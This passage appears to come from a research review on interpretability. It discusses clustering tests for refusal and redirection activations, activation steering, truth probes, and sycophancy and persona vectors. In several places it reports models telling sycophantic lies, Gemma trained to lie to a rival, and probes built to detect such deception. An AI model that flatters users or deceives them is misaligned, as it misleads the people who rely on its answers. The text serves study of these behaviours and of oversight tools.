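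Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, removed the main directions of variation from the activations of several image classifiers, then measured the share of classes with two peaks in what remained. That share didn't distinguish the classifiers with nearly bell-shaped classes from those with long-tailed ones, so long tails aren't a reliable sign of separate groups. Shin and Kim also tried describing each class as several bell-shaped clouds, but this didn't catch the classifiers' mistakes as well as measuring the distance to nearby examples.

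### Counting clouds

A mixture model describes the data as a sum of K bell-shaped clouds. Adding clouds always lets the model fit its own data better, so researchers compare models on held-out data or use the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2 ln L + m ln n

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, m is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. The rule is to choose the model with the lowest BIC. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) uses this rule to choose the number of clouds for each of seven groups of unsafe concepts in an image generator.

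The rule can miss real groups when there are many dimensions. If each cloud has its own mean and variance in all 4,096 dimensions, a second cloud adds 8,193 parameters. With 1,000 examples, these add a penalty of about 56,600 to BIC. Two equal groups 4 standard deviations apart along one dimension improve the fit term by only about 340, so a single cloud would have the better BIC. If the researcher first reduces the activations to ten dimensions, the penalty is only about 145 and the rule can detect the groups, provided the reduction keeps the direction that separates them.

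BIC can also favor several clouds when there are no separate groups. In an example from *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), it selects three clouds for a set of spectra, and held-out spectra support the choice. But the clouds overlap heavily. The spectra vary continuously, and the extra clouds describe tails that are longer than those of a single bell-shaped cloud. A mixture model can therefore describe activations well without dividing them into behaviors.

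### Comparing clusters with simulated data

Researchers can also compare the real clusters with those k-means finds in data that has only one group. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) describes a procedure called SigClust, which splits the real data in two with k-means and measures how tight the clusters are. SigClust then simulates many datasets from a single bell-shaped cloud, splits each the same way, and checks whether the real clusters are unusually tight. The same comparison works with silhouette scores.

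K-means puts nearby points together, so its clusters would easily score better than random divisions even if the data formed a single cloud of points. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) used k-means to group measurements of eight models' internal activity while the models solved mathematics problems. In all 40 combinations of model and dataset, the clusters had higher silhouette scores than 200 random divisions into clusters of the same sizes, which doesn't by itself show that the groups are real.

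Language model judges found a shared approach in 77 to 82 percent of the clusters, compared with 6 to 11 percent of the control groups. For each cluster, the judges saw the five solutions nearest its center, while the control groups were random solutions from other clusters. Neighboring points in a continuous cloud would probably also have more in common than random ones, so this is good evidence that a solution's position reflects its approach, but not that there are gaps between clusters.

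Simulating a bell-shaped cloud is a stricter comparison, but it assumes that any single group has that shape. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026), a study of the knotted cords the Inka used to keep records, reports that the real clusters did better than those in most of the simulated bell-shaped data (p = 0.002 to 0.043). The researchers then shuffled each measurement independently across the cords, which kept its skewed distribution but destroyed any relationship between measurements. The shuffled data had an average silhouette score of 0.259, compared with 0.062 for the real data. The real data departed from a bell shape because individual measurements were skewed, not because there were distinct types of cord.

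*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* compares real activations with both kinds of synthetic data. The researchers followed a curved path between two activations and measured how much the next few layers stretched each part of it. Paths between real activations usually had a strongly stretched region, which the paper calls a barrier, but paths between synthetic activations usually did not. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996.

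Activations therefore don't behave like one bell-shaped cloud. But the real pairs came from random positions in ordinary documents, so barriers seem to separate almost any two activations. A barrier between a refusal and a redirection would be evidence of two groups only if it were higher than the barriers between two refusals or between two redirections.

Researchers can also check whether clusters reappear in a new sample, one of the approaches in *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022). Clusters that change from sample to sample are poor evidence of real groups. Stable clusters can still be artificial, because k-means will cut a single long cloud of points across the middle every time.

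### Groups that come from topic or template

A gap between groups can be real but unrelated to how the model replies. If every refusal in a dataset is about weapons and every redirection is about pets, the activations may form two groups because of the topic. Differences in task or in the fixed wording around each request can also separate the activations, as they may have in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. The tests above can't detect this, because they check only whether groups exist.

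Matched prompts help by keeping everything else the same. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) builds pairs that share an identical frame and differ only in the words that decide the label, usually about seven. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) matches each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. If the topic adds t to both activations in a pair and the labels add u and w, the difference is

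(t + u) − (t + w) = u − w

Researchers can then look for groups among these differences instead of among the activations themselves.

This doesn't remove every confound. The edits can follow their own pattern. For example, many of Son and colleagues' matched prompts might replace a person with an institution. The topic may also change the label's effect instead of just adding to it, and then the differences will still group by topic.

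Another approach is to vary the possible confounds. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trains probes on text in one language, length, tone or style, tests them on others, and finds no significant effect on accuracy. To test for groups, a researcher could find the direction from refusals to redirections using requests about weapons, then check whether responses to requests about pets show a gap along that direction.

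Goudarzi and colleagues used a similar control, writing two paraphrases of each of 50 problems, along with prompts that requested different methods of solution. Changing the method moved solutions to a different cluster in seven of eight model conditions, while paraphrasing mostly didn't. So the clusters probably don't reflect only the problem or its wording. But the same result could occur if methods varied gradually and k-means divided the range into clusters, since a large change is more likely to cross a boundary than a small one.

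For refusals and redirections, the closest match is several replies to the same request, which keeps the topic and template identical.

### Steering to the midpoint

A gap between groups may not affect the model's behavior, since later layers could handle activations in the gap well. The most direct test is to set the model's activations to a point in the gap and see what it writes.

As before, let n, r and d be the centroids of compliant replies, hard refusals and redirections, all measured at the same layer early in the reply. The researchers take new borderline requests that the model normally answers and steer each one in three ways:

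h′ = h + (r − n)

h′ = h + (d − n)

h′ = h + (½(r + d) − n)

All three pushes use the same strength setting, but the push toward the midpoint may be shorter. If refusals are centered at (4,0) and redirections at (0,4), the midpoint is (2,2), and the push toward it has length 2.8 instead of 4. The researchers should also try pushes of length 2.8 toward each center. If those have little effect too, the midpoint may have failed only because the push was weak. A push of the same length in a random direction would show how much incoherence comes from disturbing the model at all.

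People who don't know which push produced a reply then label it as a hard refusal, a redirection, a mixed reply, an incoherent one or a compliant one. A mixed reply might refuse flatly and then hint at help without offering a usable alternative. With 200 replies for each push, differences of less than about 10 percentage points could easily be chance. The main possibilities are:

| How the activations are arranged | Expected result at the midpoint |
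|---|---|
| Two groups, and later layers move activations into one or the other | Clear refusals and clear redirections, with few mixed replies |
| Two groups, and later layers can't use the region between them | More incoherent or compliant replies than at either center |
| A redirection is a refusal plus an alternative | Refusals that offer weaker or less frequent alternatives |
| One group that the analysis cut in two | Much the same replies as at both centers |

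An even mixture of clear refusals and clear redirections would be the hardest result to interpret, because it could come from two groups or from one gradual quantity that sets the odds of each kind of reply. To tell these apart, the researchers could steer to ten points along the line from r to d and sample several replies to each request at every point. If there are two groups, the replies to a given request should switch abruptly from refusals to redirections, whereas a gradual quantity should shift the odds steadily. The researchers would need to examine each request separately, because requests that switch abruptly at different points can look gradual when averaged together.

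In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They computed a centroid for each answer in Llama 3.1 8B, then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a straight line between two centroids. The model's answers jumped between days that aren't next to each other, and in some tasks, unrelated words became more likely near the midpoint than any valid answer. When the points instead followed a curve fitted through the centroids, the answers moved smoothly from one day to the next.

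A bad midpoint doesn't prove that there are separate groups, because a single curved group can also have an empty middle. Representations of the days of the week, for example, lie around a ring. Researchers could check for a curved group by looking for real replies along a curved path between the two centers, perhaps refusals that offer progressively more help. The average would be a poor target in either case, but if such a path exists, a developer could steer along it to get intermediate replies, whereas with two separate groups the developer would have to choose one.

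## Do helpfulness, honesty and other values split into groups too?

Most research on groups of good behavior concerns refusal, but other values also cover several kinds of behavior. A helpful chatbot answers when the dog owner asks how to report noise to the city. If the owner types only "How do I make it stop?", it asks what "it" is. It corrects the owner's belief that dogs bark only when they are hungry, and it doesn't flatter the owner about a badly written letter to the neighbor. Researchers have measured directions related to some of these behaviors. They have studied honesty more, and there averaging over different kinds of examples can help.

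### Statements with and without "not"

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and their negations with "not". They recorded the activation at the end of each statement and looked for the direction from false to true. At one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction for statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the direction for their negations. A probe trained on only one kind can therefore fail on the other.

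Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model may also represent how closely two things are associated. Close association correlates with truth in affirmative statements like "Tokyo is in Japan", but with falsehood in negated ones like "Tokyo is not in Japan". A direction learned from affirmative statements alone would then capture association as well as truth.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea into a formula. They approximate the activation for a statement as

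a = μ + τt_G + τpt_P

where μ is the mean for the statement's topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements but from true to false in negated ones.

The mean difference between true and false statements is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Pooling equal numbers of each cancels t_P, which reverses sign, and leaves 2t_G. In Llama 3 8B, classifying by t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds on topics left out of the training data, while classifying by t_P mislabeled nearly all the negated ones. The lie detector Bürger and colleagues built from this analysis was 94 percent accurate on simple statements and 95 percent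 on lies in more realistic situations.

The formula also explains how the angle between the two kinds of statement can vary. If t_G and t_P are at right angles and have lengths G and P, the cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated directions is

(G² − P²)/(G² + P²)

This is near −1 when t_P is much longer, 0 when the lengths are equal, and near 1 when t_G is much longer. Marks and Tegmark saw all three cases in one model, where the directions for cities were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, then aligned in later layers.

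Pooling helps only if the mix of affirmative and negated examples is reasonably balanced. If a share s of the examples is affirmative, the pooled vector is proportional to t_G + (2s − 1)t_P. If P² is twice G², the pooled vector ranks false negated statements above true ones once more than 75 percent of the examples are affirmative.

### Pooling can improve a probe and weaken steering

Marks and Tegmark also used their vectors to make models treat false statements about Spanish words as true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as true ones. Adding negated statements to the city data raised the mean-difference vector's score from 0.77 to 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

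A second pair of datasets gave a different result. Adding statements like "x is smaller than y" to statements like "x is larger than y" cut the score from 0.71 to 0.26 in the smaller model, though it made the probe more accurate. In the larger model, the score barely changed (0.67 and 0.66). Marks and Tegmark call the failure surprising, but their plots suggest an explanation. In the smaller model, the direction from false to true for one kind of statement is opposite to that for the other, so most of the average cancels. The short vector that remains may point the right way, which is enough for a probe, but be too weak for steering. In the larger model, the two kinds share a direction, so little cancels.

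### Lies that a truth probe misses

A lie told to please someone differs from a factual statement much more than a negated statement does. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe for any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes had an AUROC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to match the user's. They did equally badly on statements that followed an instruction to play a dishonest person.

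A probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on every one of them, so poor transfer between two kinds doesn't prove they have no direction in common. Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer only moderately well (R² = 0.56), while a version that gives more weight to directions where activations vary more predicted it almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The same problem could affect comparisons of refusal directions, where a low cosine similarity may come mostly from dimensions that hardly matter.

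Some of the separation seems to arise when developers train a model to be a chat assistant. Probes for factual and other ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

Steering Llama 8B with directions for single kinds of truth raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5 percent on average, while steering with the shared direction lowered them by about 7 percent. These effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which favors directions learned from facts. The direction specific to sycophantic lying lowered the odds even more than the shared one.

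*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a probe can fail when its training data is narrow. In a simple game, Gemma 2 9B learned through rewards to report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, which means its ranking was almost completely reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

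With allies, the true number and the answer that the game rewards are always the same, so the training data can't distinguish them. With rivals, they are always opposite. Labeling a balanced mixture of the two cases by the true number cancels the rewarded answer from the mean difference. The reverse labeling would cancel the true number, so the choice of label depends on what the researcher wants to measure. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples. The prompt stated the secret number, so the probe may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt.

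### When the part that cancels is the value

Agreement with a user has the same structure as negation, but here pooling does harm. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built separate mean-difference vectors for agreeing with a user's correct claim, agreeing with an incorrect one, and praising the user. They used arithmetic problems and simple facts, and kept only questions that the model answers correctly when the user offers no opinion.

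In Qwen3 30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers and 0.07 by layer 25, though they moved closer again from layer 30. Praise stayed below 0.2 with both. Steering along one direction mostly changed only the matching behavior. The table gives average changes across layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Steered behavior | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
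|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the three behaviors have distinct representations. The evidence is strong for praise, but genuine and sycophantic agreement might instead be different combinations of the same components. Suppose that agreeing with the user shifts an activation by A and that giving a correct answer shifts it by T. If all four combinations of agreeing and being correct are equally common, the direction for genuine agreement is proportional to A + T and the direction for sycophantic agreement is proportional to A − T.

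Bürger and colleagues' formula has the same form, and it fits the change in cosine similarity. Agreement dominates in the early layers, and by layer 25 correctness is about 93 percent as strong as agreement. The formula also fits the selective steering. Both parts of A − T push the model toward echoing the claim when the user is wrong, but they push in opposite directions when the user is right, so genuine agreement hardly changes.

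Pooling the two kinds of agreement cancels T and leaves A, a vector for agreement in general. Steering against A should make a model less likely to agree even when the user is right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar problem with a mean-difference vector that was meant to target sycophancy but captured agreement in general. Steering against that vector reduced agreement with correct facts by 30 percent with neutrally worded prompts, but by only 3 percent with the casual wording used to build the vector.

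These cases suggest that averaging helps when the examples share the component that matters and differ in irrelevant ways, and does harm when the differences are part of the value. A truth vector should not depend on whether a statement contains the word "not", so canceling the effect of negation improves it. But a vector against sycophancy should depend on whether a claim is correct, and canceling correctness removes the distinction it is meant to capture. A researcher has to decide which differences matter before pooling the examples.

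### Clarifying, correcting and declining to flatter

No published study appears to compare directions for all four helpful behaviors in one model, so whether they align or conflict is mostly unknown.

The closest work on clarification is about recognizing ambiguity. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), a model calls a question about the birth year of the "current Dalai Lama" unambiguous until an ambiguity vector is added. It then calls the phrasing slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title, although "current" settles the matter. Recognizing ambiguity is only part of asking for clarification, and the steered model in this example doesn't ask anything. Joad and colleagues' direction for incomplete requests did make models ask for more context, but they built it to study refusal.

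The best evidence on false premises comes from a test in which a user keeps insisting on a false assumption over several turns. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that steering toward sycophantic agreement made Qwen3 30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine agreement vector. Correcting false premises seems to have something in common with resisting sycophancy, though the effect is small. Correcting false premises can also conflict with answering questions. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that models do worse on ordinary questions when they check for false assumptions unreliably.

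Sycophancy may itself have several parts. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) finds three factors in people's ratings of chatbots: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. All three belong to one overall construct, but people tended to see obsequiousness as negative and excitement as positive. A vector that suppresses all three could therefore remove excitement that users like. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes that sycophancy also has different motives, such as keeping the peace or gaining favor. Neither paper establishes that a model has separate groups of activations for these factors or motives.

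### Character traits in different settings

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. One vector per trait is enough only if the trait works much the same way wherever it appears.

*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behavior, such as being organized or taking financial risks. Depending on the scenario, the model makes a choice for itself, gives everyday advice, recommends a way to do a task, or does the task. The same model behaved somewhat differently in each setting. Its scores on the 20 patterns had an average correlation of 0.76 between settings, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the scenarios within one setting.

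Vectors built only from the model's own choices still worked in all four settings. Across seven models, moving from one end of the steering range to the other changed how often the model chose the targeted option by an average of 80 percentage points in the original setting and 67 points when it did tasks. Researchers may therefore be able to average over settings safely. But Liu and colleagues don't report how similar the vectors would be if each were built from a different setting.

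The vector for a trait depends on whether it is built from the reasons for acting a certain way or from the final answers. One set of vectors, called Behavioral Mode Axes, was built from written reasons, and another set was built from the answers. For the same trait, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37. In one scenario, the model finds six bags of groceries mixed up in the kitchen, and it leaves them there when either vector for being less organized is applied. With the vector built from reasons, its stated reason is that improvising feels more natural, while with the one built from answers, it is that it isn't in the mood to unpack and doesn't think it's a big deal.

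Counting choices would treat these two results as the same. It would also miss cases where a vector produces the right choice through a different trait, much as different refusal vectors can make a model refuse for different reasons. In Llama 3.1 8B, a trait's own vector changed choices by 78 points on average. Vectors for unrelated traits, at nearly right angles to it, changed them by 43, and random vectors of the same length changed them by 9.

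Most of the 20 traits had clearly different directions, and the median cosine similarity between pairs, ignoring sign, was 0.13. If all 20 directions were at right angles to each other, their average would have a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with each one, so a single vector for "good character" would represent very little of any trait.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, try to recover the parts of such a mixture. They match each activation from texts with a property to the most similar activation from texts without it, and take the difference. They then train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences, steer with each direction it finds, and have a language model describe the effect. They report that one vector, for unsafe replies, also contained components related to rejecting requests. As with k-means, finding several parts this way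 doesn't show that the examples form separate groups.

### Side effects on other values

If a vector mixes several concepts, steering one value should also change others. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 17 datasets. They measured side effects, which they call entanglement, as

√(average squared change on the datasets outside the target)

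The score counts unplanned improvements as well as harm, so changes of +10, −10, 0 and 0 points on four datasets would give a score of 7.1, even though the average change is zero.

Social behaviors such as sycophancy, along with moral and political judgments, changed the most, while reasoning ability changed by less than 2 percent on average. Some effects went in opposite directions in different models. For example, steering against answers that contradict a supplied text made Gemma's political answers lean further left and Llama's further right.

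Accuracy also split into parts. In Llama, two methods reduced claims that no source supports. One of them also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, but the other, from Panickssery and colleagues, increased them. In Qwen, reducing one kind of bias could worsen another.

The balance between benefits and side effects depended heavily on the target behavior. With a steering method based on mean differences, the improvement in bias scored 5 to 7 times as high as the side effects, depending on the model. For made-up or contradictory answers, the ratio was 0.31 in Llama and 0.49 in Qwen, and the target behavior got worse in Gemma. Applying the steering only to selected prompts generally improved the balance but didn't remove the side effects.

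These tests measure behavior, so they can't show whether the vectors were mixtures. A vector may affect a second value because the examples used to make it also differed in that value, or because later layers use one direction for several purposes. Either explanation could fit a case described by Ogasawara and colleagues. Steering Llama 2 7B away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but also its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth vector raised warmth only to 30.

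When they rewrote the activations in coordinates that treat the two traits as independent, warmth reached 42 or 43. Sycophancy was 51.5, the same as when they added both vectors. The new coordinates can't fully explain the gain in warmth, because adding a fixed amount to one coordinate is the same as adding a multiple of that trait's original vector. The methods may therefore also have differed in strength.

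Researchers could address the problem earlier by balancing the examples so that warm and cold replies are equally common in both the sycophantic and the honest sets. If steering against sycophancy still made the model colder, the overlap would be in the model rather than the data.
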